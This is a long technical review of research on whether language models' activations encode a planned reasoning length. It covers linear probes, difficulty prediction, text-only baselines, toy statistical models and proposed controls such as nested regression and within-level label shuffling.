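A linear probe on a model's activations is better at ranking questions by how hard students find them than by how hard the model itself will find them. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only at 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Much of the human difficulty can be predicted from the words in the question, though the activations improve the prediction.

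Measurement probably explains some of the gap. The success rate for gpt-oss-20b comes from only five attempts per question, so it can take six values. The model also succeeds more often as effort rises, which leaves less variation to predict. But the Qwen models made 50 attempts per question, and the correlation was still only 0.64.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also counted all of gpt-oss-20b's output tokens. At every effort level, the model wrote more on questions that students find harder, and the relationship grew stronger as effort rose. It wrote more on these questions even when it could solve them reliably. They conclude that the length of the reasoning reflects human difficulty more than the model's risk of failure.

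This fits the second view well. A question's difficulty for humans is the same whichever model answers it, so a scout could recognise it as easily as the model that will think. A plan based on the model's own prospects should instead follow that model's chance of success. However, *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* reports a negative result which shows that not every model-independent measure of difficulty works.

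The evidence that human difficulty matters more than the model's own success rate is weaker than it first appears. As effort rose, output length also became more negatively correlated with success rate, so it followed both kinds of difficulty more closely. Questions that are hard for students are often hard for models too, so separating the two would require comparing questions with the same success rate but different human difficulty, across the whole dataset. The plots of average length against each measure do not show this comparison.

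### Reasoning models and their baselines

If reasoning training taught models to estimate difficulty so that they could budget their thinking, difficulty should be easier to read from a reasoning model's prompt activations than from those of a similar model without that training. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compares six such pairs. The reasoning models were QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and four R1-Distill models. Each had an instruction-tuned counterpart from the same family, such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for QwQ-32B.

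The researchers used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). They scored each problem's difficulty from the successes and failures of 32 models, then trained probes to predict that score from the last prompt token.

The reasoning models had no general advantage. On programming problems, the difference in R² between the two models in each pair was close to zero, and its sign varied from pair to pair. Reasoning training therefore doesn't seem to make difficulty easier to decode with a linear probe before generation.

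Ordinary models carry about as much information about a problem's difficulty as reasoning models do, even though they don't write long chains of thought. This suggests that the information doesn't originate as a thinking budget. But reasoning training may have taught models to use an existing difficulty estimate to plan how long to think, and this comparison doesn't rule that out.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tried steering one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, along a direction associated with difficulty while it was thinking about programming problems. Average reasoning length changed by no more than about 5 per cent, and random directions had much the same effect. This result may not count against the idea that length follows from represented difficulty, because before finding the direction, the researchers had removed the part of both the activations and the difficulty scores that varied with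 length. They did this to study other effects of difficulty, but it may have removed the part that would have changed the length.

### Length is more than difficulty

In the simplest version of the second view, the probe detects difficulty, and harder problems take longer. Milios and Pal tested something close to this. They built a second predictor that used the scout's activations only to estimate each candidate's chance of success, and then inferred length from those estimates. If the probe detected only difficulty, this predictor should do as well as the probe trained on length.

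On the six mathematics and programming datasets, the predictor based on success did nearly as well as the probe trained on length, which saved between −3.0 and 4.3 per cent relative to it. On the other three datasets, the probe saved 18.4 per cent (MMLU-Pro), 15.3 per cent (SuperGPQA) and 22.6 per cent (BIG-Bench Extra Hard). The SuperGPQA result is the least certain, because when Milios and Pal divided the data afresh ten times, the probe's advantage was statistically clear in only five.

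This appears to be because difficulty and length are only loosely related on these three datasets. For each candidate, Milios and Pal measured a problem's difficulty by how often the other candidates solved it. This measure explained about half the variance in log length on LiveCodeBench, AIME and CodeContests, and about a third on Omni-MATH and APPS. On MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, it explained less than a fifth. A factual question can be very hard and still need only a short answer, because a model that doesn't know the fact may gain little by thinking longer.

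Even on programming problems, predicted success reflects more than difficulty. Among LiveCodeBench problems that every other candidate always solved, those with a lower predicted chance of success still had longer outputs.

Difficulty and subject, even together, are therefore too narrow to explain what the probe reads. On MMLU-Pro, a router that forecast length from measured difficulty and subject saved less than 4 per cent relative to median lengths, while the probe trained on length saved 29 per cent in the same comparison. The relevant property is easier to identify on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where each of the 23 tasks has its own fixed instructions and answer format, and predictors that used only the text did as well as the scout.

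A property of the problem can still explain all these results, since every forecast came from a model that never answered. Milios and Pal's comparison between datasets is an especially clear example. They matched problems from different datasets by how often the candidates solved them, and found that the average lengths still differed by a factor of about three. A probe on the scout's activations, trained on neither of the two datasets, predicted these differences with a correlation of 0.95. The probe accounted for 90 per cent of the squared difference, compared with 30 per cent for forecasts based on predicted success.

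Transfer to new datasets doesn't show that a probe reads a plan, because the features that predict length can be general without belonging to the model that will think. Transfer does suggest that a probe has learned more than which kinds of problem run long in one dataset, since a probe that had only memorised those should fail on the next. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes on natural-language datasets to predict, throughout an answer, how many tokens remained. In 29 of 44 tests on a different dataset, these probes did better than that dataset's own median. But the scout's probes also transfer. On four of seven new datasets, a router using them kept nearly all of its usual saving, or more, without new examples.

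Once difficulty and subject have failed to fully explain the probe's predictions, the remaining property of the problem may be close to the usual length of a solution to that kind of question. Models could learn this from worked solutions in their training data, as they learn the usual length of a sonnet. The signal would then be about length itself, as the planning view requires, and the two views would differ only on whether the model uses it to decide when to stop.

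## The case that length is settled while the model reasons

A model may stop thinking because it has reached an answer and finished whatever checks it tends to make. On this view, the model never stores a planned length. The text written so far determines how likely the end-of-thinking token is at each position, and the token becomes likely once that text contains the answer and the checks. The length of the reasoning depends on which approaches the model happens to sample and whether they work.

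Anyone who holds this view has to explain why researchers can predict thinking length from the last prompt token. A toy model shows that explaining this is fairly easy.

### A toy model with no stored length

Suppose a model reasons in steps of a few sentences, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of completing the solution. The model stops when a step succeeds, so it takes 1/0.1 = 10 steps on average. If a harder problem lowers the chance to 2 per cent, it takes 1/0.02 = 50 steps on average. A probe that distinguishes the two problems can therefore predict that the second will take five times as long, even though the model has not planned a length for either.

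Run lengths vary widely. On the easier problem, 27 per cent of runs end within three steps and 12 per cent last more than twenty. If the chance of finishing is *p* at each step, the variance of the length is (1 − p)/p², which is 90 for the easier problem and 2,450 for the harder one. The standard deviations are 9.5 and 49.5 steps, almost as large as the averages.

In a dataset with equal numbers of both problems, the between-question variance would be 20² = 400 and the average within-question variance 1,270. A probe that always recognised which problem was which would have a correlation of √(400/1,670), or 0.49, with the length of a single run and 0.85 with the mean of eight runs. If Sheng and colleagues used the eight-run mean as their target, a model with no stored length could produce their correlation of 0.84.

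Repeated runs on the same problem can also have similar lengths without a plan. Suppose a problem has 25 stages that the model must complete in order, each with a 10 per cent chance of completion per step. The average is 250 steps. If the stages are independent, their variances add up to 25 × 90 = 2,250, so the standard deviation is 47 steps, or 19 per cent of the average. As a rule of thumb, when each stage varies by about as much as its own average, a problem with *k* stages has a relative spread of 1/√k, which for 25 stages is 0.2. Lengths that stay within 20 per cent or so of their average are therefore no proof of a plan. (The stages may not be independent. A clumsy method chosen early can slow down everything after it, and lengths then vary more.)

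The expected number of remaining steps partway through a run is more informative. In the one-stage problem, a model that has spent 30 steps without success still has 10 to go on average. In the 25-stage problem, the expected number drops by 10 each time the model completes a stage and stays the same in between. If the model were instead counting down from a stored length, the number would drop by one with every step.

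### How far ahead the activations reach

If the length depends on what happens during the reasoning, early activations should contain little information about where the reasoning will lead. Liyan Xu and three colleagues at Tencent tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, an ICML 2026 paper. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small neural network that compresses an activation to 256 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result. Because it is nonlinear, it can pick up information that a linear probe would miss. The team trained separate versions to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

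They applied it to twelve tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the second model by reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Its chains of thought averaged about 1,300 characters, against 10,600 for Qwen3-32B, and had a more regular form. Xu and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper limit on how much planning a probe could find.

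Even in this model, the probe could not predict far ahead. The correct token was among its top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy fell after that, especially on factual questions. It could predict further ahead only on tasks with repetitive working, such as Parity, which asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a string. Accuracy on Qwen3-32B was much lower.

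The probe also couldn't read the final answer to a Parity question until very late. Just after the 7-billion-parameter model processed the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, about the same as a coin toss. After the last digit, it gave 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94. On commonsense and general knowledge questions, the probe could often guess the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But on almost every task, its early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without a chain of thought.

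This is good evidence that the models don't compute the solution in advance, but a model could predict how much work remains without computing the result. In Parity, for example, it could do so from the length of the string.

Another task, Cycle, is more relevant. The prompt lists connections between numbered points, which form either one loop or two separate loops, and asks whether a path leads from one point to another. In an example from the 7-billion-parameter model, the model starts at the first point, writes one connection per line, reaches the target on the 31st line and answers yes. In a single loop of 100 connections, the target can be anywhere from 1 to 99 connections away, and the model has to trace the path to find out how far. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got only 45 per cent of these yes-or-no questions right, so it apparently couldn't trace the path before it started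 writing. This would explain why the probes predicted thinking length so poorly here.

In their slides for *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, the researchers draw a broader conclusion, "No reliable internal clock for global length", but the evidence for it is weaker. They present the length predictions as heat maps, without correlation coefficients. They also trained each layer's length probe on all the tasks with training data and on positions throughout the reasoning, and kept only 5 per cent of the tokens in Qwen3-32B's training traces. Few of the training examples can therefore have come from the very start. Sheng and colleagues fitted their probes to a single position and a single dataset, which is easier.

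Some results count against the view that models stop when they find the answer. In a Parity example from Qwen3-32B, the model counts nine sevens in a string of 14 digits and concludes that the count is odd. It then lists every digit again and recounts before it closes the chain of thought. On average it wrote 6,390 characters per Parity question, while the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 1,699 and was right more often (98 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for Qwen3-32B). Both models had the same problems, so the difference in length must come from how each model works and how much checking it does before it stops. The amount of checking might depend on how the reasoning has gone, or it might be a fixed habit.

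Xu and colleagues also tried skipping the chain of thought whenever Tele-Lens predicted the answer with high confidence within the first five tokens. With their stricter setting, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16 per cent of commonsense questions and 12 per cent of general knowledge questions, but on none of the Parity questions. Average accuracy across the twelve tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points, although the model skipped its reasoning on only 2.8 per cent of questions overall. If the answers to the skipped questions were available almost immediately, the time needed to find them can't explain how long the model would otherwise have reasoned.

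### A countdown against a fresh reading

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether a model's activations during an answer contain information about the answer's length that was missing at the start. They took the probe's prediction at the last prompt token and subtracted one for each token written, which is how the estimate would develop if nothing in the answer changed it. They compared this countdown with a second linear probe that predicts the number of remaining tokens from the activations at each position.

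The countdown matters because remaining length depends partly on position. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the prompt-end probe had 0.72 times the median baseline's error, and the probe that reads every position had 0.52 times the error of its corresponding baseline. The countdown reached 0.63 without using any activation after the prompt, so the drop from 0.72 to 0.52 overstates what the later activations add.

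In the table, the first number in each cell is the countdown's mean absolute error in tokens over all positions in the answers. The second is the error of the probe that reads every position.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 / 36.6 | 94.5 / 76.7 | 82.9 / 66.9 |
| MATH | 123.3 / 109.9 | 131.9 / 123.1 | 132.2 / 122.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 123.3 / 123.6 | 127.2 / 133.5 | 141.1 / 138.6 |
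| OpenThoughts-1k | 129.1 / 131.5 | 191.8 / 196.0 | 158.2 / 133.6 |
| TriviaQA | 60.9 / 50.1 | 140.9 / 116.8 | not run |
| Counting up | 29.8 / 34.4 | 31.6 / 33.4 | 137.8 / 69.5 |
| Counting down | 4.8 / 4.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 | 37.4 / 20.8 |

The fresh reading is better than the countdown by more than a token in 13 of the 20 cases, the countdown is better in five, and the two are within a token of each other in the other two. The fresh reading cuts the error by 17 to 19 per cent on GSM8K and by 7 to 11 per cent on MATH.

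So the activations usually gain some information about length as the answer proceeds, as we would expect if length is settled along the way. The gain is modest, and part of it may be trivial. Near the end of an answer, the text often shows that the model is about to finish, for instance when it is writing out the final result. A probe can detect this from the activations, while a countdown that started too high will still predict dozens more tokens. Because the errors are averaged over all positions, they don't show whether the probe is also more accurate than the countdown in the middle of an answer, where a change in the expected length would be more interesting.

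If length depends on events during reasoning, the fresh reading should help most on OpenThoughts-1k, whose problems call for the longest reasoning. It helps considerably on Mistral-7B, but the countdown is slightly better on the other two models. Those two results are only weak evidence against the view that length is settled during reasoning, because the probes had just 800 training problems on this dataset and the 1,024-token limit removed about a third of Llama's answers, presumably those in which the most had happened. None of the three models is a reasoning model.

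### The jump at "Wait"

Unlike a countdown, which can only go down, a probe that reads every position can raise its estimate if the answer takes an unexpected turn. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such rises where a model retracts what it has written, using the word "Wait" as the sign of a retraction. They chose Qwen3-4B on GSM8K because their larger models made few mistakes on these problems. Llama-3.1-8B never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 answers.

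In one of Qwen3-4B's longer answers, the probe's estimate of the remaining length drops to 7 tokens when the model states that someone is 25 years old. After a paragraph break, the estimate rises to 71. The model then writes "Wait" and begins to object that this can't be right, and the estimate jumps to 277. The answer actually continued for another 802 tokens. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the effect, but it shows how little of the remaining work the probe could detect before the model changed course.

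The researchers compared each of the 55 occurrences of "Wait" in 1,287 answers with 100 positions from other answers that were about as far into the text and at which the probe was about as inaccurate. The probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait". At the comparison positions it fell by an average of 0.7, close to the one-token drop that a perfect estimate would show. The estimate rose at 95 per cent of the occurrences of "Wait" and at 48 per cent of the comparison positions. "Wait" had the largest average rise of the 7,938 different tokens in these answers.

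This rise would be expected if length is settled during reasoning, since a model that was about to stop would need more time after finding a problem with its answer. But Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe may simply have given a large weight to the word "Wait". That word tends to come before long stretches of text in the training data, so a regression would learn to add tokens whenever it appears. The comparison positions can't rule this out because they contain other words. A better test would use only occurrences of "Wait" and measure whether the estimate rises more when more text follows.

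The result also covers only one model and one easy dataset. All 55 retractions came from the half of the answers on which the probe was least accurate, and 53 of them from the worst quarter.

Whatever the probe has learned, the word "Wait" itself seems to affect length. Merzouk and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which inserting "Wait" into a model's reasoning made it think for longer. A "Wait" that the model happens to sample could have the same effect, and nothing at the last prompt token determines whether the model will sample one.

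### Predictors that update during generation

Engineers who need to forecast length have also turned to predictors that revise their estimates as the model writes. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* notes that in reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, so a single estimate can't fit them all. The paper's prompt-only predictor averages the activations over the prompt, giving more weight to tokens after which the model is less certain what comes next. On a benchmark that includes long reasoning and repeated sampling, its average error was 111 tokens, compared with 146 for the best competing method. To handle varying answers to one prompt, the paper adds a second predictor, which combines the prompt's activations with those of the tokens written so far and re-estimates the remaining length at every token.

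To stop at the right moment, a model only has to detect that its output is complete. It doesn't have to encode the stopping point a thousand tokens earlier. The reasoning behind both predictors is therefore wrong to infer that a model able to determine when to stop must carry signals about the eventual length.

*Fuel Gauge* describes thinking much like the toy model does, as a series of steps where the end-of-thinking token either appears or doesn't. It reports that the token's probability is nearly zero until the model is about to stop. A constant chance of stopping at each token therefore describes real reasoning poorly, and the steps in the toy model have to be larger units, such as an attempt at a solution or a check.

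The predictor in *Fuel Gauge*, a network with 82,000 parameters, reads the last eight activations from one layer and estimates what share of the thinking remains. This "fuel level" starts at 1 and falls to 0. The program then fits a straight line through all the readings so far and takes the point where the line reaches zero as the predicted thinking length. If the level has dropped to 0.8 after 1,000 tokens, the forecast is 5,000 tokens in total.

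The researchers trained the network on 200 chains of thought from general knowledge questions and tested it on harder material. They measured error as the sum of all errors divided by the sum of the true lengths. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the fuel method's error was 0.27. Always predicting the average length gave an error of 0.50, and a similar network trained to output the length directly gave 0.58. Across two text models and two that also take images, the fuel method's error on science and mathematics questions was between 0.27 and 0.32.

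The method can't make a meaningful forecast at the start, because the correct initial fuel level is 1 for every question, whether the model will write 500 tokens or 20,000. The forecast depends entirely on how fast the level falls during reasoning. Its developers see the good results as evidence that thinking length is predictable in advance, but if anything the results show that activations track progress, as one would expect from the 25-stage version of the toy model.

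It is hard to tell how much accuracy the method gains after the start, because the published errors are averages over the whole chain of thought. In a plotted example, the forecast moves steadily towards the true length while the direct network's forecast barely changes. But some improvement is automatic, because after 4,000 tokens any sensible forecast of the total must be above 4,000, and the uncertain part is a smaller share of the total. A baseline that always predicts the average length ignores how many tokens have been generated, so it is easier to beat than the countdown.

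In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues train a separate language model to estimate the remaining length at every token. Its target is −(1 − γʳ), where *r* is the number of tokens left and γ is a constant slightly below 1. If γ is 0.999, the target is −0.10 with 100 tokens left and −0.63 with 1,000 left. The formula maps lengths from a few tokens to over 32,000 into the range between −1 and 0, which makes training more stable. The best possible prediction is the average of this quantity over all the ways the text might continue, and that average exists at every token even if the model writing the text has no stored length.

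The length model can also influence what another model writes. At each token, a program raises the probability of likely candidates after which the length model predicts less text. Zhang and colleagues used this method to shorten Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers on GSM8K to about 200 tokens on average, and the model still solved 63 per cent of the problems. When answers were simply cut off to reach the same average, only 6 per cent were correct. They conclude that the unmodified model already had shorter successful solutions available. For an ordinary instruction-tuned model, at least, the length of a correct answer depends a good deal on which of several plausible words it picks.

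### Revised plan or no plan

Defenders of the planning view can reply that a model might set a length before it starts, then increase it after finding a mistake. Readings taken during an answer would then be better because they reflect the updated plan, and the jump at "Wait" would be the point where the plan was revised.

The reply is reasonable, but there must be a limit on how much the plan can change. If the plan changes at every token to match the remaining work, we would see the same behavior as if the model only kept a running estimate that didn't affect when it stopped. We can tell the two apart only if the plan holds to some extent when the work turns out longer or shorter than planned.

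Suppose a model working on the 25-stage problem gets through the first ten stages in 50 steps instead of the usual 100. If it has no plan, the remaining 15 stages will still take 150 steps on average, so it will finish after about 200 in total. If it has a fixed allowance of 250 steps, it has 200 left and may spend the extra 50 on more checks. If the first ten stages take 150 steps instead, a model without a plan still needs about 150 more, while a model with the allowance has only 100 left. If the model partly revises its plan, the number of remaining steps would fall between these two predictions.

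Researchers could test whether a model has an allowance for how much it writes by running it repeatedly on the same question and recording when it first states its eventual answer and how much it writes after that. If the model checks for longer in runs where it reaches the answer early, it is behaving as though it had an allowance. If the amount of checking is unrelated to how long the answer took, there is no sign of an allowance. The runs need to run to completion, because discarding those that hit a length cap removes the ones where the model both answered late and checked for a long time. This alone would make late answers appear to lead to less checking.

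The timing of revisions could provide further evidence. If a model revises its plan before it writes the revision, the estimate should rise before the word "Wait" appears. Merzouk and colleagues measured the change from the token just before "Wait" to "Wait" itself, so their probe did not detect that part of the rise one token earlier. This fits better with an estimate that follows the text than with one that directs it, but the result is hard to interpret because the probe may give weight to the word itself.

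Observation alone may not show whether a model plans its reasoning length, because a model that habitually checks quick answers more thoroughly would look much like one following a plan. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the supposed plan while leaving the text unchanged, and see whether the model stops at a different point.

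## What the probe adds to the text of the question

If a model plans its thinking length, its activations should predict that length better than the question's wording and a difficulty label do. If they don't, recognising the kind of problem is enough to explain the probe's success.

### What a difficulty label alone can predict

As an invented example, suppose MATH's five difficulty levels are equally common and thinking lengths within each level have a standard deviation of 1,200 tokens.

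| Level | Mean thinking length | Distance from the overall mean of 3,850 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | −1,850 | 3,422,500 |
| 2 | 2,750 | −1,100 | 1,210,000 |
| 3 | 3,500 | −350 | 122,500 |
| 4 | 4,500 | 650 | 422,500 |
| 5 | 6,500 | 2,650 | 7,022,500 |

The squared distances average 2,440,000, which is the variance between levels. The variance within levels is 1,200² = 1,440,000. A predictor that gives every question its level's mean therefore explains 2,440,000 / 3,880,000, or 63 per cent, of the total variance. Its correlation with the actual lengths is √0.63 = 0.79.

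That is almost as high as the correlations above 0.8 that Sheng and colleagues report on MATH. The comparison depends heavily on the spread within levels, which they don't report. If the standard deviation were 2,400 tokens instead of 1,200, the label alone would give a correlation of only 0.55, and 0.8 would be much more impressive.

A correlation within each level would show whether the probe captures more than the level, but Sheng and colleagues report only correlations across all five levels together. In the invented example, a probe that captured only the level would have a correlation of 0.79 overall and zero within levels, while one that captured the level and reached 0.84 overall would have a correlation of about 0.45 within levels. MATH also covers seven subjects, so the strictest test would compare questions that share both subject and level.

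A lower correlation within difficulty levels would not by itself be evidence against planning, because lengths vary less within a level while the random variation between runs, which can't be predicted from the prompt, stays the same. A high correlation within levels would not prove planning either, since the five levels are coarse and some level 5 questions are much harder than others.

*Scout Before You Route* reports the closest published result on long-thinking models. On the LiveCodeBench problems that every other candidate always solved, the rank correlation between the scout's forecast of success and output length was still −0.65 to −0.85. So activations can carry a good deal of information about length among problems that score as equally easy on a measure of difficulty. These activations came from the scout, though, so the information cannot be the answering model's plan.

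Differences between source datasets can inflate a correlation, just as differences in difficulty can. In Milios and Pal's data, between 24 and 40 per cent of the variance in each candidate's log length lies between benchmarks, so a probe tested on a mixture gets credit for recognising whether a question comes from a programming contest or a knowledge quiz. They therefore compared their probe with a router that knew each question's benchmark and used the median length for that benchmark. On a mixture of all nine benchmarks, the probe saved 22.4 per cent relative to that router without the benchmark labels. Sheng and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting and testing on MATH alone.

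### Predictors that see only the text

The activations at the last prompt token depend only on the prompt, so a good enough program could compute from the text anything a probe finds there. Comparing the probe with a text-only predictor tests how much processing it takes to predict the length of the reasoning from the prompt. If a word count predicts the length as well as the probe does, the probe's success is no evidence that the model estimates it.

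Merzouk and colleagues made this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They fitted a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, using the question's length in tokens, characters and words, and the frequencies of up to 5,000 terms, with more weight on rarer ones. They fitted the regression and the probe on the same training questions and tested both on the same held-out questions.

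| Predictor of answer length | Mean absolute error (tokens) | Improvement on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Median length for every question | 58.7 | |
| Length of the question | 52.4 | 6.3 |
| Word frequencies | 52.0 | 6.7 |
| All text features | 50.5 | 8.2 |
| Probe at the last prompt token | 42.3 | 16.4 |

Two text features, question length and word frequencies, together improve on the median by 8.2 tokens, which is half of the probe's gain. Their separate gains add up to 13.0 tokens, so the two features largely overlap. The probe must use something that they miss, because it improves on their combined result by another 8.2 tokens.

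Word frequencies ignore word order, so they can show that a problem contains "twice" and "fewer", but not whether the second calculation needs the result of the first. A school arithmetic answer gets longer with each step, so a rough count of the steps could explain the probe's advantage over word frequencies. To make that count, the model would have to understand something about the problem, but it would not have to decide how much to write. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' results on difficulty, vocabulary similarly accounts for much of the predictive accuracy, and activations improve on it.

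GSM8K is also a narrow dataset. All its questions are short arithmetic stories, so a text predictor has little to distinguish them by. The same features might recover much more of the gain on a dataset that mixes subjects and formats, and less on one with uniform wording. The table can't replace a text baseline on MATH or on a reasoning model. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* that reported accuracy changes with the model, dataset and sampling settings even when the predictor stays the same. A fair text baseline therefore has to use the same questions and runs as the probe.

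Milios and Pal tried stronger text predictors on models that do think at length. One used 44 statistics of the prompt, including its length, the count and size of its numbers, its inequality signs and 34 keyword counts. Others used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. They included an embedding model with 4 billion parameters, as many as their scout, to rule out model size as an explanation. They scored each method by how much money a router saved when using it, and gave every method the same predictions of which candidates would succeed.

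The table gives the saving from the scout's probe, in per cent, relative to a router that uses the alternative in the column heading.

| Dataset | Median lengths | 44 text statistics | 4-billion-parameter embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 27.8 | 20.7 | 16.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 31.5 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 23.4 | 20.0 | 15.8 |
| AIME | 14.9 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 33.0 | 19.1 | 7.0 |
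| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 23.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

These figures imply that, on the first four datasets, the text statistics capture between about 5 and 30 per cent of the probe's saving over median lengths, and the embedding captures roughly 40 to 60 per cent. These percentages are approximate because each comparison covers a slightly different range of accuracies. Simple surface cues therefore don't explain most of what a probe can predict about long outputs in mathematics and programming. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard they explain nearly all of it, because the text identifies the task.

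Text predictors may understate how well output length can be predicted from a question's text. Milios and Pal had only a few hundred training problems per dataset, and a regression on keyword counts must learn from those problems alone which words go with long outputs. A language model's activations already organise questions by what the model learned from a vast amount of text. With 20 training problems, text statistics saved nothing on LiveCodeBench or Omni-MATH relative to median lengths, while the scout's probe saved more than 22 per cent on each. More training problems narrowed the gap but did not close it on either dataset.

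### Nested regression

Comparing two predictors side by side doesn't reveal how far they overlap. A nested regression does. The researcher first predicts length from what is already known, such as the text features and the difficulty label, and records R². Then the researcher adds the probe's prediction as one more input and fits the regression again:

gain = R²(known features + probe) − R²(known features)

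Dividing the gain in R² by 1 − R²(known features) gives the share of the remaining variance that the probe explains. In the invented MATH example, the level alone has an R² of 0.63. If adding a probe brings the correlation to 0.84, R² rises to 0.71. The gain is 0.08, or about a fifth of the variance that the level left unexplained. Both regressions need testing on questions that weren't used to train the probe or fit the regressions, because extra inputs always improve the fit on the training data.

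Milios and Pal ran this kind of regression on their long-thinking candidates, but in the opposite order, starting with the scout's probe and then adding measured difficulty (how often the other candidates solved the problem). Together with the R² of each predictor alone, their result also gives a rough figure for how much the probe explains beyond difficulty. The first three columns below are medians over the five candidates, and the last is calculated from those medians.

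| Dataset | R², difficulty alone | R², probe alone | Gain from adding difficulty to the probe | Gain from adding the probe to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 0.33 | 0.71 | at most 0.05 | about 0.4 |
| APPS | 0.38 | 0.63 | at most 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.30 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.54 | 0.73 | at most 0.05 | about 0.2 |
| CodeContests | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.13 | about 0.1 |
| AIME | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.16 | about 0.1 |

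On the first three datasets, the probe already captures nearly everything that measured difficulty could contribute, and much more. On CodeContests and AIME, the scout apparently can't predict from the prompt how hard some problems will be, so difficulty measured by running and grading the other models adds information that the probe lacks.

To show that the activations contain information beyond difficulty, a probe must predict thinking length better than difficulty alone does. That improvement isn't enough to establish a plan. The probe in the table does better than difficulty on every dataset, but it also works on another model's activations.

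Failing the test would not refute planning either. If a model set its thinking length entirely by its estimate of difficulty, its plan would depend only on that estimate, and the probe would add nothing to a regression that already included it. Controlling for difficulty removes any part of a plan that depends on difficulty, along with mere correlation. So a nested regression can show that the probe has found something besides difficulty, but not whether the model uses its difficulty estimate to set its thinking length.

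### Prompts that give the length away

Surface cues are clearest when the prompt fixes how much the model has to write. In Merzouk and colleagues' counting tasks, for example, a probe only has to recover the number in the prompt.

In the Parity task from *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, the link between the prompt and the length of the reasoning is less obvious because the prompt doesn't state a length. But the models usually go through the string digit by digit, so a string twice as long takes about twice as much reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the high correlations on Parity and Subsum as evidence of planning. A regression on prompt length alone would be the natural check for both tasks.

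The same difficulty applies to *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow instructions about response length, then uses a regression on the activations at the first generated token to predict the actual length. The prediction is poor in the early layers and improves sharply around layer 10, which the paper interprets as the model forming a global length strategy. But when the model obeys an instruction to write a certain length, a probe can predict the actual length by recovering the requested length from the activations.

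A surface cue can still be part of a plan. A model that stops at zero after counting down from 200 must have used the 200 somehow. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) finds that many of the texts on which its probes respond strongly involve counting down to the end of a sequence. Often the model has to infer the target, for example by recognising that a text is a tweet or that all earlier DNA sequences in a list had the same length. In such cases the cue is in the text, and the model appears to track how much remains.

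A high score on Parity or counting is therefore compatible with a plan, but it is no better evidence of one than the prompt's length or a number in the prompt. The poor predictions on Cycle are more informative, because the prompt's length doesn't help there.

### Shuffled labels

As a control, Hewitt and Liang retrain a probe on random labels to measure how much of its score comes from the probe's own flexibility.

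Merzouk and colleagues applied this control to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, but only to the probe that predicts the remaining length at every position in an answer. They trained one copy on targets shuffled across a batch of answers and another on targets shuffled within each answer. On the true targets, these copies had errors of 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, close to the median baseline's 70.2. The probe trained on unshuffled targets had an error of 34.5.

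For the second copy, shuffling within each answer removed the link between position and remaining length but kept the answer's average remaining length, which is about half its total length. The copy learned that average as well as possible but improved on the baseline by only 2.6 tokens, so most of the real probe's advantage comes from tracking how far along the answer is. This control supports the claim that activations during an answer carry information about progress, but it doesn't test the prediction made before the answer starts.

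Even for a probe at the last prompt token, the usual control of shuffling the length labels would not rule out surface cues. Shuffling breaks the link between length and everything in the question, including its words. A regression on word frequencies would therefore succeed on real labels and fail on shuffled ones, just as a probe that had found a plan would.

A more useful version would shuffle lengths only among questions of the same difficulty level. In the invented MATH example, a probe trained on these shuffled lengths could still learn each level's mean, so it could reach a correlation of 0.79 with the true lengths. If a probe trained on the real lengths did better than that, the improvement would have to come from differences within levels. Researchers could also add subject or source dataset to the grouping.

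The ordinary shuffle would be more useful on the counting tasks. Their training and test sets both contain one answer for every number from 0 to 300, so both sets have the same 301 prompts and the same activations at the last prompt token. A probe could in principle do well on the test by memorising a length for each prompt. Giving each number a random length, and using that length in both sets, would show how much the probe can memorise.

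### Datasets the probe was not trained on

The table breaks down Merzouk and colleagues' transfer tests by type of data. They used the probe that works throughout the answer. A test counts as a success if the probe beat the new dataset's median.

| Training data | Test data | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Another natural-language dataset | 19 of 26 |
| Natural language | Counting | 10 of 18 |
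| Counting | The other counting task | 2 of 6 |
| Counting | Natural language | 0 of 22 |

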